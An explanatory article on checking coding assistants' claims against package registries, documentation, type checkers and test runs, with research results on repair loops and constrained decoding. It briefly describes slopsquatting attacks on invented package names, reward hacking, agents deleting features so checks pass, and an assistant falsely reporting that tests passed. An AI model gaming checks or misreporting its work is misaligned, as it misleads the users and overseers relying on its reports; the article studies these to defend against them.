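# Grounding coding assistants against package registries, documentation and execution

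## What a coding assistant claims and what can check it

A coding assistant is a language model that writes code for a user. Some assistants only produce text, which the user copies and runs. Others, called agents, run commands, edit files and install software themselves. The output of both kinds includes claims about things outside the model, such as that a piece of software exists, that it accepts a certain instruction, that the program works or that the tests passed. Grounding an assistant means tying those claims to something that does not depend on the model, such as a public index of software, an official manual or the result of running the program.

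Programmers usually build on packages, which are units of reusable code that someone has published under a name and that anybody can install with one command. People install packages from a public index called a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025 and handled an average of 81,000 requests a second (PyPI, 2025). Almost anyone can publish there. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) note in *Package Hallucinations* that uploads are anonymous and that nobody vets them rigorously.

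Users install a package under its registry name, but code loads it under an import name, which can differ. The two names usually match, as with numpy, but the image-processing package Pillow loads as PIL because it began as a copy of an older package with that name. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, matching names are a convention that PyPI does not enforce.

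A package contains functions, which are named operations that a program can call. A call usually passes the function values, known as arguments, and gets a value back. Every value has a type, such as number, text or list. Documentation describes the functions for human readers, and its most exact part is the signature, the line that lists a function's arguments and their types.

A type checker reads code without running it and reports calls and values that do not fit their declared types. For example, the Python type checker mypy reports that the list in `x = [1, 2]; print(x())` is not callable. A test runs the code on an input for which someone has written down the right answer. The specification, a statement of what the code is supposed to do, determines which answer is right. In everyday programming, the specification is often just the user's request in plain words.

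### One answer, eight claims

Suppose a user has a folder of scanned reports in PDF form and wants the tables in them as data. The assistant's answer (a made-up one, about a real package) starts with an install command and two lines of Python:

```
pip install tabula-py

import tabula
tables = tabula.read_pdf("report.pdf", pages="all")
```

Three sentences follow. The result will be a list of tables. The package is well suited to scanned files. All tests pass.

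This advice contains at least eight claims, some of them implicit, and each can be wrong independently of the others. A checker is any program that accepts or rejects a claim without relying on the model's assertion that it is true. The table lists the checkers for each claim and their rough costs. Where no program can complete the check, the table lists the person who has to.

| Claim | Checker | Rough cost | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
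|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: there is a package called tabula-py | Registry lookup | One web request | Someone has registered the name | Who registered it, and what it does |
| Identity: it is the package the user needs | Registry entry and project page, compared with the request, usually by a person | Minutes of reading | The description fits the request | Whether the description is honest |
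| Function and argument: `read_pdf` exists and takes `pages` | Official documentation, or a look inside the installed package | One page lookup | Both names exist in that version | Whether the user has that version, and what the call does |
| Types: `pages` may be `"all"`, and a list comes back | Type checker | One command, without running the code | The kinds of values fit together | Whether the values are right |
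| Behaviour: the code extracts the tables | Test run | A fraction of a second per file, plus the work of writing down the right answers | Correct output on the tested files | Every other file |
| Fitness: the package suits scanned files | Documented limits, then a trial on the user's own files | A search and a short trial | It works on the files tried | The remaining files, and whether another tool does better |
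| Safety: installing it does no harm | Malware scan, file fingerprint, human review | Seconds for a scan, hours for a review | No known sign of malice | New or well-hidden malice |
| Work report: the tests ran and passed | Command log, or a second run of the tests | One run of the test suite | Those tests pass on that copy of the code | Whether the tests cover what the user asked for |

Whether a package exists is the easiest claim to check. PyPI's *Index API* describes one request that returns a named project's files and another that returns every project name on the registry, so a tool can download the list of names once and check against it locally. The lookup ignores capitals and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as equal. Tabula-py, for example, is on the registry, and its entry, PyPI's *Simple wrapper for tabula-java, read tables from PDF into DataFrame*, offers version 2.10.0.

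Checking that the answer names the right package takes more care, because this package has different names for installing and importing. The code imports it as `tabula`, but the registry has another package by that name, which PyPI's *tabula* describes as "Ascii table" and which has nothing to do with PDF files. An assistant that inferred `pip install tabula` from the import line would have named a real package, but the wrong one. The answer here gives the correct install name.

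For the function and its argument, tabula-py's official documentation gives the signature, here with most of its arguments cut:

```
read_pdf(input_path, ..., pages: str | int | Iterable[int] | None = None, ...)
    -> List[DataFrame] | Dict[str, Any]
```

The upright bar means "or", so `pages` can be text such as `"all"` or `"1-2,3"`, a single page number, or a series of page numbers. A call that leaves it out reads only page 1. The function returns either a list of DataFrames, which are tables in the format of the Python data package pandas, or a dictionary, which stores values under labels. The dictionary is presumably for JSON output, which the caller can request with another argument. The answer's claim about a list of tables is correct for the call as written.

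Behaviour is harder to check in this example. The documentation prints the results of two calls on the same sample file. The call that omits `pages` and adds a setting named `stream` returns a table of 32 cars with twelve columns, including the cars' names. The other call sets only `pages="all"`, as the assistant's answer does, and correctly returns four tables. But its table of cars has only ten columns. The names and the last column are missing, and the column headings are in the first row of data. A type checker would not detect these errors because the call still returns a list of DataFrames, as expected. A test that only counted the tables would also pass. Catching the loss requires a written specification of what the table of cars should contain.

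Running the code takes little time. In *tabula-py 2.8.0 now uses jpype to launch JVM* (2023), the package's developer timed one read of a sample PDF at 75 milliseconds. A run also shows whether the computer has the other software a package needs, which no registry lookup can show. For example, tabula-py's README lists Java as a requirement, but the install command does not supply it, so the program fails on a computer without Java even if every name in the code is correct.

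The assistant's claim that the package suits the task is false for ordinary scanned files. A scan is a picture of a page, and according to tabula-py's *FAQ*, the package does not support image-based PDFs. (A scan that has been through text recognition has a layer of text under the picture and might work.) The warning appears under a question about empty results, so the likely symptom is a program that runs without an error but returns nothing useful. Looking up every name in the answer would not reveal the problem, because the package exists and is the one the assistant meant, and the function, the argument and the types are all correct.

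No automated check can fully establish that a package is safe. PyPI's pages carry a notice that it is "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". A tool can compare a downloaded file with its published fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. A match shows that the file arrived unaltered, but not what its uploader intended.

Unlike the others, the last claim, that all tests pass, belongs to the assistant's work report, which is its own account of what it changed, ran and found. The claim concerns a past event. Running the tests again shows whether they pass now, but only a log of commands kept by something other than the model shows whether the assistant ran them. An assistant that only produces text cannot have run the tests, so its claim is false even if they would pass.

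### Bugs and hallucinations

Most mistakes in machine-written code are of a kind that software has always had. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish these code errors from code hallucinations. A code error is a defect in a grounded program, where the task is solvable and the algorithm or package exists, but the model has used it wrongly. A code hallucination is ungrounded because the model introduces a thing, property or claim that does not exist or cannot hold.

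They offer a practical test, which is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what the code is grounded in. Quicksort is a standard sorting method, so a version with one boundary in the wrong place is an error that a small correction can repair. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because no such module exists and debugging can't fix the code without removing the import. Code presented as an implementation of "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring", a fast method of factoring numbers that nobody has ever devised, is also a hallucination. Such code may well run, but the claim about what it does is false.

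In the PDF example, an answer that left out `pages`, and so read only the first page, would contain an error that adding the argument would fix. An answer that called an invented function, such as `read_scanned_pdf`, would contain a hallucination. The sentence about scanned files falls near the boundary because the model has picked a real function that is wrong for the purpose, a case Dasu and colleagues also discuss. They count this as an error if the function could meet the request under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function does not have. By that rule, the two lines of code alone might count as an error, since some scans do contain text, but the accompanying sentence makes them a hallucination. Registries and type checkers can't make this distinction because they don't check prose.

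Dasu and colleagues also sort hallucinations by the earliest stage at which ordinary programming tools would catch them. Some are not valid code and fail to parse. Others parse but install, import or call something that does not exist, so they fail when someone tries to build or run the program. The rest, 43% of the hallucinations in their benchmark, use only real packages and functions and run normally, but a comment, a function's name or the explanation around the code makes a false claim.

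A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry. Unlike a false theorem, which stays false, an invented package can become real, because anyone can register its name. In an attack called slopsquatting, attackers prompt a model, note the package names it invents, publish malicious code under one of them, and wait for a user who gets the same suggestion. Whether a package exists is the easiest question in the table to check, but the answer can change overnight even if the model's output stays the same.

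### False passes and false alarms

A checker can err by accepting a wrong claim (a false pass) or by rejecting a correct one (a false alarm).

Mypy's documentation describes a false pass. When mypy cannot find type information for a package, it reports an error on the line that imports the package. It then treats everything in the package as type `Any`, so it accepts every later call, including calls to functions that don't exist. In the documentation's example, a call to `foobar()` on a module named `does_not_exist` passes. The module may be missing, or it may be a working package whose developers never added type information. In the second case the import error is mostly a nuisance, and programmers often silence it with a short comment in the code. The report is then clean even though mypy has checked none of the calls to the package.

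Official documentation can produce false passes too. One example in tabula-py's FAQ still calls `read_pdf` with a `spreadsheet` argument, which the current signature lacks. An assistant that copied the example could cite an official page for code that the current version should reject.

False alarms often come from circumstances that have nothing to do with the claim. PyPI reported that server errors intermittently interrupted downloads for about two weeks in August 2026, causing some installations to fail. A tool that treated any failed installation as proof of an invented package would have flagged real ones. Type checkers can also raise false alarms. Suppose the assistant's next line selects the first table with `tables[0]`. The line is correct for this call, but the signature also allows the result to be a dictionary with text keys, not numeric ones, so a type checker that can see the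 signature should flag the line.

Whether a pass is false depends on the claim being checked. A lookup that finds the name tabula on PyPI correctly establishes that a package with that name exists. If the user then concludes that this is the package for PDF tables, the user has mistaken a pass on existence for a pass on identity. Many of the errors that can occur with tool checks have this form, and they are harder to fix than a faulty checker because every individual result is accurate.

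### Where a check can stand

Automated oversight means checking an AI system's work by machine, so that people need not inspect every output. Coding assistants are a small case where this already works in part. They produce code faster than anyone can read it, and Spracklen and colleagues observe that developers under pressure to deliver often lack the time to examine it closely. A program can quickly check some of the claims in that code without consulting the model, such as whether a registry lists a package name or whether a test passes. Other claims in the same output, such as those about fitness and safety, have no exact answer that a program can look up. Because both kinds occur together, code is a good place to study how much machines can check and what happens to the claims they can't.

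Developers of coding assistants can add a check after, before or during the writing of code. Garak, a security scanner that Dasu and colleagues describe, checks finished code by extracting its imports and comparing them with a stored copy of the registry's list. In documentation retrieval, a program finds the relevant pages and puts them in the model's input before it starts writing. In constrained decoding, a program acts as the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), blocking every next token that would make the output invalid.

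The remaining place is the model's training, where developers can teach the model to write code that passes a check by using a verifiable reward, which a checker computes without a human or learned judge. They can also train the model to abstain, which means saying that it does not know or that the request cannot be met. Training on a reward risks reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. For instance, a model that learned to satisfy a test that only counts tables could get full marks for the table of cars with no car names in it.

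## The case for checking finished code with tools

Checking an assistant's code is simplest after the model has written it. A checking tool needs no access to the model, so it works on output from any vendor, and a company can keep it when switching models. Given the same code and reference data, it gives the same result every time. It also takes little computing time. In *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) checked 200 Python snippets in under 0.2 seconds on one laptop processor.

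The other argument for an outside checker is that it does not share the model's errors. A model that invents a function because the name sounds right may well approve the same name when it reviews the code. A list of functions taken from the library itself won't contain that name.

In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) had two open models rewrite 51 pieces of Android code to replace an outdated function with its successor. One model's rewrites contained invented names in 26 cases and the other's in 21. A program then checked the names in each rewrite against an index built from Android's official specification. Every flag it raised was correct, and it caught 73% of the hallucinations in one model's code and 90% in the other's. When GPT-5-mini judged the same code, only 67% and 50% of its flags were correct, and it caught 67% and 56% of the hallucinations. GPT-5-mini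 saw the signatures of the old and new functions but not the whole specification, so the program's advantage probably came as much from having the specification as from not using a model.

### Looking up the packages

For Python, the check on whether packages exist takes five steps:

```
INPUT  the assistant's answer, the user's project, and a table that
       links import names to registry names
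       (PIL -> pillow, sklearn -> scikit-learn, ...)

1. EXTRACT    From each install command, take the package names without
              options or version numbers. Mark them "firm".
              Parse the code. From each import, take the part of the
              name before the first dot.
2. SET ASIDE  Drop imports that belong to Python's standard library
              or to the user's own project.
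3. MAP        If the table lists an import, switch to its registry name
              and mark it "firm". If not, keep it and mark it "guess".
4. NORMALISE  Put names in lower case. Turn each run of hyphens,
              underscores and dots into one hyphen.
5. QUERY      Ask the registry for each name.
              found                    -> EXISTS
              not found, "firm"        -> ABSENT
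              not found, "guess"       -> UNKNOWN
              time-out, server error   -> UNKNOWN
```

Parsing turns the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, so a program can distinguish a real import from the word "import" in a comment. Standard library modules, such as `json`, come with Python. A tool that looked for them on PyPI could raise a false alarm or find an unrelated package with the same name.

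The "unknown" category matters because an import is weaker evidence than an install command. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers a request for safe password storage with `import securehashlib`. Python's standard library has a `hashlib` but no `securehashlib`, and at the time no package had that name. From the import alone, a tool can't rule out a package that is imported under that name but registered under a different one. It can ask the assistant for the install command, which contains the exact name to look up in the registry.

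A guessed package name can be wrong even if the registry lists it. In the PDF example, a tool that saw only `import tabula` and had no entry for it in its table would find the unrelated "Ascii table" package and report no problem.

Krishna and colleagues used a simpler check because they were measuring models rather than protecting a user. They used the scanner garak to compare imports with stored lists of package names and release dates. In January 2025 the lists contained 3,391,235 names for npm, 604,814 for PyPI and 169,823 for crates.io, the Rust registry.

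Krishna and colleagues also count a package as hallucinated if it was first released after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learned the name from that package. A tool could use release dates in the same way to flag some of the names that attackers have registered, but it would also flag genuine new packages.

### Functions, arguments and types

Once the package is known to exist, a tool can check the calls to it in much the same way. Khati and colleagues' program loads each library the code imports, lists its public functions, and compares every call with the list. If the code calls `pd.read_exel`, which doesn't exist in pandas, the program flags the call and substitutes the closest spelling, `pd.read_excel`. The list comes from the installed copy, so it matches the user's version. But loading a Python package runs its code, so the registry lookup and any safety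 check have to come first.

Khati and colleagues tested the program on 161 faulty snippets and 39 sound ones, which they had produced with GPT-5 for five popular libraries. It flagged 141 of the faulty snippets and none of the sound ones. This is a good result, but the test favoured the program because the faulty snippets were of the kinds it targets. The 39 sound snippets are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A tool that wrongly flagged 7% of sound code would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. The automatic corrections worked for 124 of the 161 faulty snippets. In some of the failures, the program corrected the spelling but left the wrong function in place, as when it changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` in code that needed `np.mean`.

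A type checker goes further because it follows values through the program. Suppose the assistant's PDF code continued with `tables.head()`. The `head` method shows the first rows of a DataFrame, but `tables` is a list of DataFrames, and lists have no such method. A type checker with access to tabula-py's signature should report this mistake, as well as missing arguments, misspelt argument names and values of the wrong type.

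The results in practice are less impressive. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, ran two type checkers, mypy and Pyright, on Python code that six models had written for three benchmarks. The tools detected between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. Some of those detections were lucky, since a tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore examined 600 hallucinations that had made programs fail and judged whether any tool that only reads code could plausibly have caught each one.

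| Benchmark | Flagged by either tool | Flagged for the right reason | Could plausibly be caught without running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data science) | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex (short requests, 79 libraries) | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench (139 libraries) | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much the tools could still improve. No such tool could catch the remainder beyond the last column, although part of it is due to the benchmarks rather than the models. In Odex and BigCodeBench, vague task descriptions accounted for about a third of the apparent hallucinations.

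Many of the misses involve values whose type depends on the data. In pandas, averaging one column of a table can give a different type of result from averaging two, so the checker has to determine how many columns the code selected. Type descriptions are also often too coarse. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional array, but its description doesn't specify dimensions, so a list of pairs passes the check and the program fails when it runs. Packages with no type information are worse still, because mypy accepts every call to them. Miranda-Pena and colleagues avoided much of that problem by automatically generating type descriptions for the libraries, which most projects don't do.

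False alarms are common as well. Only 34% of the programs that GPT-4 wrote for BigCodeBench and Pyright flagged contained an error. GPT-4 and the other models in the study are old, but these blind spots come from Python and its libraries, so a newer model doesn't remove them.

Languages that require types give the checker more information. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) provides limited evidence of this effect from a single software project. During the observed period of Claude Opus use, 42% of the project's commits (saved sets of changes) in TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, were fixes, compared with 48% in Python. With a weaker model running on the company's own machines, the figures were 63% and 87%. The two languages did different jobs in the project, so types are only one possible explanation for the difference.

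### Running the code

Even a perfect type checker would miss most of the wrong code current models write. According to *CodeTD* (2026), about 78% of incorrect programs from modern code models contain logic errors, meaning they run but don't produce the output the task describes. Finding these errors generally requires running tests.

Installing the packages and running the code is safer in an isolated environment, such as a container, which has its own files and software and which the tool can delete afterwards. A harmful package can do much less damage there if it has no access to the user's files or passwords and little or no access to the network. Running the code reveals missing software, such as Java, and shows whether the packages install together. It also tests code that depends on values a type checker can't determine, such as the number of columns in a table, because those values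 are known when the code runs.

Running a project's tests takes more work and time than a lookup. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Run or Not to Run* that the tests need the right version of the language and all of the project's packages, so somebody has to maintain a working environment for every project. A full set of tests can take minutes or hours to run and may still have gaps.

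### Sending the errors back

A checker can help fix code as well as reject it. In a repair loop, a program runs the model's code, adds any error message to the conversation, and prompts the model to try again. It repeats this until the code passes or the attempts run out.

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) describes the feedback a model gets when its code fails. If the code crashes or fails to compile (translate into runnable form), the model gets the error text and a request to fix the problem. If the output is wrong, the model gets the failed test with the expected and actual results. If the program is too slow, the model gets only a request for a faster algorithm. The model also sees all its earlier attempts.

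They tried this for up to ten rounds on the 32 programming puzzles that four models had failed most often. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of them at the first attempt and solved 22 with the loop. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra attempts, since the models had already failed these puzzles. The breakdown by type of error is more informative. The next attempt passed more tests after 15 of 17 compile errors, but after only 34% of wrong answers and 20% of time-outs. This is a generous definition of a fix, because a program that passes more tests may still be wrong. The two models trained to reason at length before answering made better use of the messages than the other two.

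The largest gain recorded here came in a language that the model barely knew. Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a rare language with very strict types. It solved 22 unaided, compared with 45 of 50 in Python. Up to five rounds of feedback from failed tests raised the total to 27, and access to the Idris reference manual raised it to 34. With up to 20 rounds of compiler errors and failed tests, GPT-5 solved 54. The extra rounds may explain some of this gain, although going from one round of test feedback to five had added nothing. On the harder exercises, most of the attempts went into getting the code to compile, and it needed few changes after that.

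The gains are smaller when the model already knows the language. *LLMLOOP* (2026) reports that a loop for Java raised the share of short problems solved in at least one of ten tries from 76% to 90%. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-sized open models as agents on larger tasks from real C, C++ and TypeScript projects. On their own, the agents introduced a compiler error in 24–37% of their attempts, and 30–74% of those attempts ended with errors still in the code. In some cases the agent had never compiled the file after breaking it, which is a good reason to run the check automatically.

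Trellis compiles the code as the agent writes it, retries from a point before the error, and reports whatever errors remain. Across 318 tasks, the share of files that compiled rose by 2.7 to 10.5 percentage points, and the share of tests that passed rose by 2.0 to 6.7 points. Removing the compiler errors left the logic errors in place, and the share of tasks fully solved rose by at most 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

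Running code may help stronger agents only a little. Lin and colleagues had Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) repair 200 real bugs, with and without permission to run tests and scripts. On average, the agents fixed 69.75% of the bugs with permission and 68.5% without it. Without permission, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long.

These results don't rule out a benefit of a few percentage points from execution. Each comparison covered only 100 bugs, and Claude Code fixed 67 with full access but 63 when the researchers blocked its test commands outright instead of just forbidding them. More importantly, Lin and colleagues ran the official tests to decide which bugs the agents had fixed. The experiment measured whether running code helps a model write a fix, so it gives no reason to skip running code to check the finished fix.

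Type checkers can also detect an error without helping a model repair it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked another model, o3-mini, to repair the failing programs, with or without a type checker's report. Before the repairs, 76.8% of GPT-4's programs for DS-1000 ran. The share rose to 82.1% with Pyright's report and to 85.3% without any report. A correct report can still be useless to the model, either because the model could have found the error by itself or because the message lacks the information needed to fix it.

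The content of a checker's message matters. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) compared messages in a text adventure game, where a checker rejects impossible commands. It found that listing the commands allowed at that point worked much better than an error alone, and that naming the location of the error was not enough. The equivalent for code would be to answer `pd.read_exel` with the names of functions that pandas does have. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), up to four rounds of compiler and test messages helped a model add error handling to existing programs, but the model still scored 11.75 points lower than a version that also received relevant context from the project.

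A checking loop can also accept the wrong repair. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) studied agents that had to correct violations of a project's design rules. Giving the agents a checker's findings improved every model's results, but some repairs passed because the agent had deleted the offending feature instead of moving it to where it belonged. In another case, the checker reported only one of four faulty calls, and the smallest model treated that report as complete. The paper recommends counting deletions separately and having the checker flag them.

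### How current agents build in these checks

Many of these tools already existed for human programmers. A language server is a program that analyses a project in the background and reports errors, definitions and possible completions to the editor. Microsoft introduced the Language Server Protocol so that any editor could work with any language server, and *SWE-Master* (2026) explains that coding agents can use the protocol too. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) counts 302 servers and 65 editors or other clients on the protocol's official website. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) describes Lanser-CLI, which saves Pyright's findings in a form that developers can replay to see exactly what information an agent had at each step.

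Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes plugins that connect the agent to a language server, which the user must install separately. After every edit, the server reports type errors, missing imports and syntax errors, so the agent doesn't need to run a compiler to find them. Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)* describes a similar arrangement for its agent Hermes, which supports about 25 servers and passes on only the errors that the latest edit introduced. In Kiro, Amazon's code editor, the agent reads errors from the language extensions the user has installed, according to Kiro's *Diagnostics tool*.

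OpenAI's Codex lets users attach their own checks through hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in the agent's work. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Verification Patterns* describes one hook that runs after each edit and returns any warnings to the agent, and another that runs the project's tests when the agent stops. If any tests fail, the second hook sends the output back to the agent and makes it continue.

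Language servers can't distinguish an invented package from a real one that the user hasn't installed yet, because they compare imports with the packages on the user's computer, not with the registry. Both produce the same "missing import" error. The obvious fix is to install the package, which completes the attack if an attacker has registered the invented name. The registry lookup therefore has to happen before the install command runs. In Codex, it could run in a hook that Vaughan also describes, which can refuse a command in advance. The lookup would stop names that are absent from the registry, and comparing release dates with the end of the model's training data would stop some of the names that attackers have already registered.

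## The case for supplying facts while the model writes

By the time a registry lookup on finished code rejects a package name, the model has written other code around it, and an agent may already have installed the package. The model then has to revise the code, and the rejection often doesn't show which name is right. It is better to supply the same facts while the model writes, to prevent invented names rather than catch them afterward.

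Developers can use documentation retrieval or constrained decoding to supply facts while the model writes. The model can still produce code that contradicts the retrieved documentation, but constrained decoding blocks any output that breaks its constraints.

### Putting documentation in the prompt

A model's knowledge of a library ends with its training data, but the library keeps changing. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program that answers questions about a PDF file using LangChain, a package for building applications on language models. The model chose the right components, but three of its import lines were out of date. For example, it imported `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, although the component had moved to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. A registry lookup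 would miss this error because LangChain exists, but the current documentation contains the correct import.

To prepare for retrieval, a program splits the documentation into short passages, often one per function, and indexes them for search. A keyword index records which words occur in which passage. Many systems instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the program searches the index, ranks the passages by how well they match and adds the best few to the prompt next to the request. The model then writes its answer as usual.

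In the PDF example, a search for "tables from scanned PDF" might return the FAQ's warning about image-based files along with the entry for `read_pdf`. So retrieval can help with claims about whether a package suits a task, if someone has written down the package's limits and the search finds them.

The idea of supplying facts while the model writes predates today's agents. DocPrompting (2022) retrieved documentation so that a model could use functions missing from its training data. Gorilla (2023) trained a model to write calls to machine-learning libraries with retrieved documentation in the prompt.

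Agents can also look up facts themselves by querying a documentation server. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, built one for docplex.cp, a Python package for solving scheduling problems. They connected it to their agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link models to outside tools. Loading all of the documentation, about 77,000 tokens, would be expensive because an agent re-sends its whole conversation at every step.

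The server offers search tools, which take a concept and return candidate function names, and lookup tools, which take exact names and return the full entries. A lookup never substitutes a similar name. If a function isn't in the documentation, the server lists it as missing and includes an instruction to resolve the gap before writing any code. In one run, an agent looked up 15 names at once and three failed. The agent had put two in the wrong module and corrected them, and the third was not in the documentation.

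Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues gave three models six scheduling problems, three times each, and ran every script once, unedited. Without the server, 14.8% of the scripts ran and reached the reference solution. A single agent using the server raised the share to 33.3%, and adding a second agent to write out the mathematical formulation first raised it to 59.3%. The second increase comes from dividing the work, since both set-ups used the same server. Average token use per script rose from about 12,000 without the server to 440,000 with one agent and 730,000 with two.

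### When documentation helps

How much a page of documentation helps a model depends on what the model has already learned. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the model's knowledge was probably out of date. They collected 270 changes to functions in popular Python libraries, mostly from after the training data of their 11 models ended. Each change replaced, altered or added a function. Each prompt briefly described the change and asked for a short program that used the new version. A second set of prompts also included the function's documentation.

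With the description alone, 74.64% of the programs at least tried to use the new version, and 42.55% of those ran. Adding documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. The run rates exclude programs that ignored the change, so they understate the gain. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough share of all programs that both tried the new version and ran, which rose from 32% to 62% with documentation.

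Ashik and colleagues conclude that documentation made more difference than model size, model family or prompts that ask for reasoning. Without documentation, 41% of the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model's attempts at the new version ran, averaged over the three kinds of change. Documentation raised this to 73%. A DeepSeek-Coder model with 25 times as many parameters reached only 56% without documentation and 75% with it. Asking all the models to reason first and then review their own code raised the overall figure from 66% to about 74%.

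The models didn't always follow the documentation they were given. GPT-4o mini, for example, called NumPy's older `unique` even when it had the documentation for the new function `unique_values`. Functions that had kept their name but changed an argument were the hardest, perhaps because the old usage is so familiar. For those functions, the share of GPT-4o mini's programs that ran fell from 78% to 70% when it had the documentation.

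The experiment also favours documentation, because the researchers supplied the correct page every time, so no search could fail, and picked changes that the models had probably never seen. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) included familiar material as well. Nine models attempted 224 office tasks, such as filing documents and scheduling meetings, by writing code that called copies of the online services Box, Slack, Linear and Google Calendar. Documentation for the relevant service raised the share of tasks completed by 7.0 percentage points. A second score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, rose by only 2.4 points, too little to rule out chance.

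Most of the benefit came from documentation for new functions. Box released functions for organising files into shared hubs in July 2025, after the training data for most of the models ended. Documentation raised the score by 19.0 points on tasks that used hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Devstral, gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the others.

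Irrelevant pages can make a model perform worse. On the Linear tasks, the average score rose by 1.7 points with Linear's documentation but fell by 4.0 points when the prompt held the documentation for all four services. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that the extra pages compete for the model's attention. A retrieval system therefore has to leave out the wrong pages as well as find the right one, which is harder when a request doesn't name a library.

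Majdoub and colleagues tested retrieval as one part of a larger system. They first found library-related errors in 84 of 100 programs that models had written with fast-changing libraries like LangChain. The most common error was importing from the wrong place inside a real library, which occurred 93 times, compared with 28 imports of things that did not exist. Their system identifies the libraries a task needs, retrieves the official documentation, writes the code, and then compiles and reviews it. On 300 tasks, it reduced library-related errors by 38% to 55%, depending on the model.

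To see which part was responsible, they removed one at a time and reran the tasks with DeepSeek-V3:

| Set-up | Library-related errors |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 196 |
| Full system | 114 |
| Without documentation retrieval | 177 |
| Without the step that identifies libraries | 164 |
| Without the review | 149 |
| Without compilation | 132 |

Without documentation, the rest of the system removed only 19 of the 196 errors. Identifying the libraries mattered nearly as much, presumably because the search depends on it. Even the full system left 114 errors, so supplying correct facts makes errors less likely but doesn't prevent them all.

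### Blocking names that do not exist

Constrained decoding can rule out certain errors completely. A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Constrained decoding blocks disallowed tokens before the software that runs the model picks the next token.

Suppose a registry contained only five packages: pandas, pdfplumber, tabula, tabula-py and tabulate. A program can store them as a tree in which names that begin alike share a branch. An asterisk marks the end of a complete name:

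```
start
 ├── p
 │   ├── andas *
 │   └── dfplumber *
 └── tabula *
     ├── -py *
     └── te *
```

The model has written `pip install` and is about to write `tabula-pdf`, which is not in this registry. With made-up probabilities, the next steps might go as follows:

| Name so far | Likely next tokens | Blocked | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `tab` 70%, `pdf` 20%, `scan` 10% | `scan` | `tab` |
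| `tab` | `ula` 90%, end of name 10% | end of name | `ula` |
| `tabula` | `-pdf` 60%, `-py` 25%, end of name 10%, `te` 5% | `-pdf` | `-py` |
| `tabula-py` | end of name 95%, `3` 5% | `3` | end of name |

At the first step, `pdf` stays available because `pdfplumber` starts with it. At the second step, the model can't stop because `tab` is not a complete name. At the third step, the program blocks the token the model would most likely have chosen.

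Blocking a token sets its probability to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to one. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token *v* is

```
P'(v) = P(v) / (sum of P(u) over every token u in A)
```

At the third step the permitted tokens add up to 40%, so the new probabilities are 62.5% for `-py`, 25% for ending the name and 12.5% for `te`. Software that always picks the most probable token would produce tabula-py, the right package. Many assistants instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and from this point they would produce tabula or tabulate three times in eight. Both are real packages, but neither extracts tables from PDF files.

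*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the full PyPI list, which then held 706,618 names. The program follows the model's output and restricts it only once an install command appears in a code block, so it doesn't interfere with ordinary sentences. A token can contain several letters, so the program checks whether all of them follow a path through the stored names. Building the structure that holds the names takes 4.4 seconds, but the program does this only once and then loads the saved result in less than a tenth of a second.

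They tested the constraint on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using another model to generate requests likely to make them invent package names. The constraint reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, adding at most 0.6 seconds.

The zero follows from the design, since the model can only write names from the list. It is still a better result than retrieval's in the same test, which lowered the rate from 8.4% to 5.8% for DeepSeek-Coder and not at all for Qwen2.5-Coder. The models' scores on a standard set of programming problems also stayed the same, but such problems rarely call for an install command, so the constraint had little chance to lower the scores.

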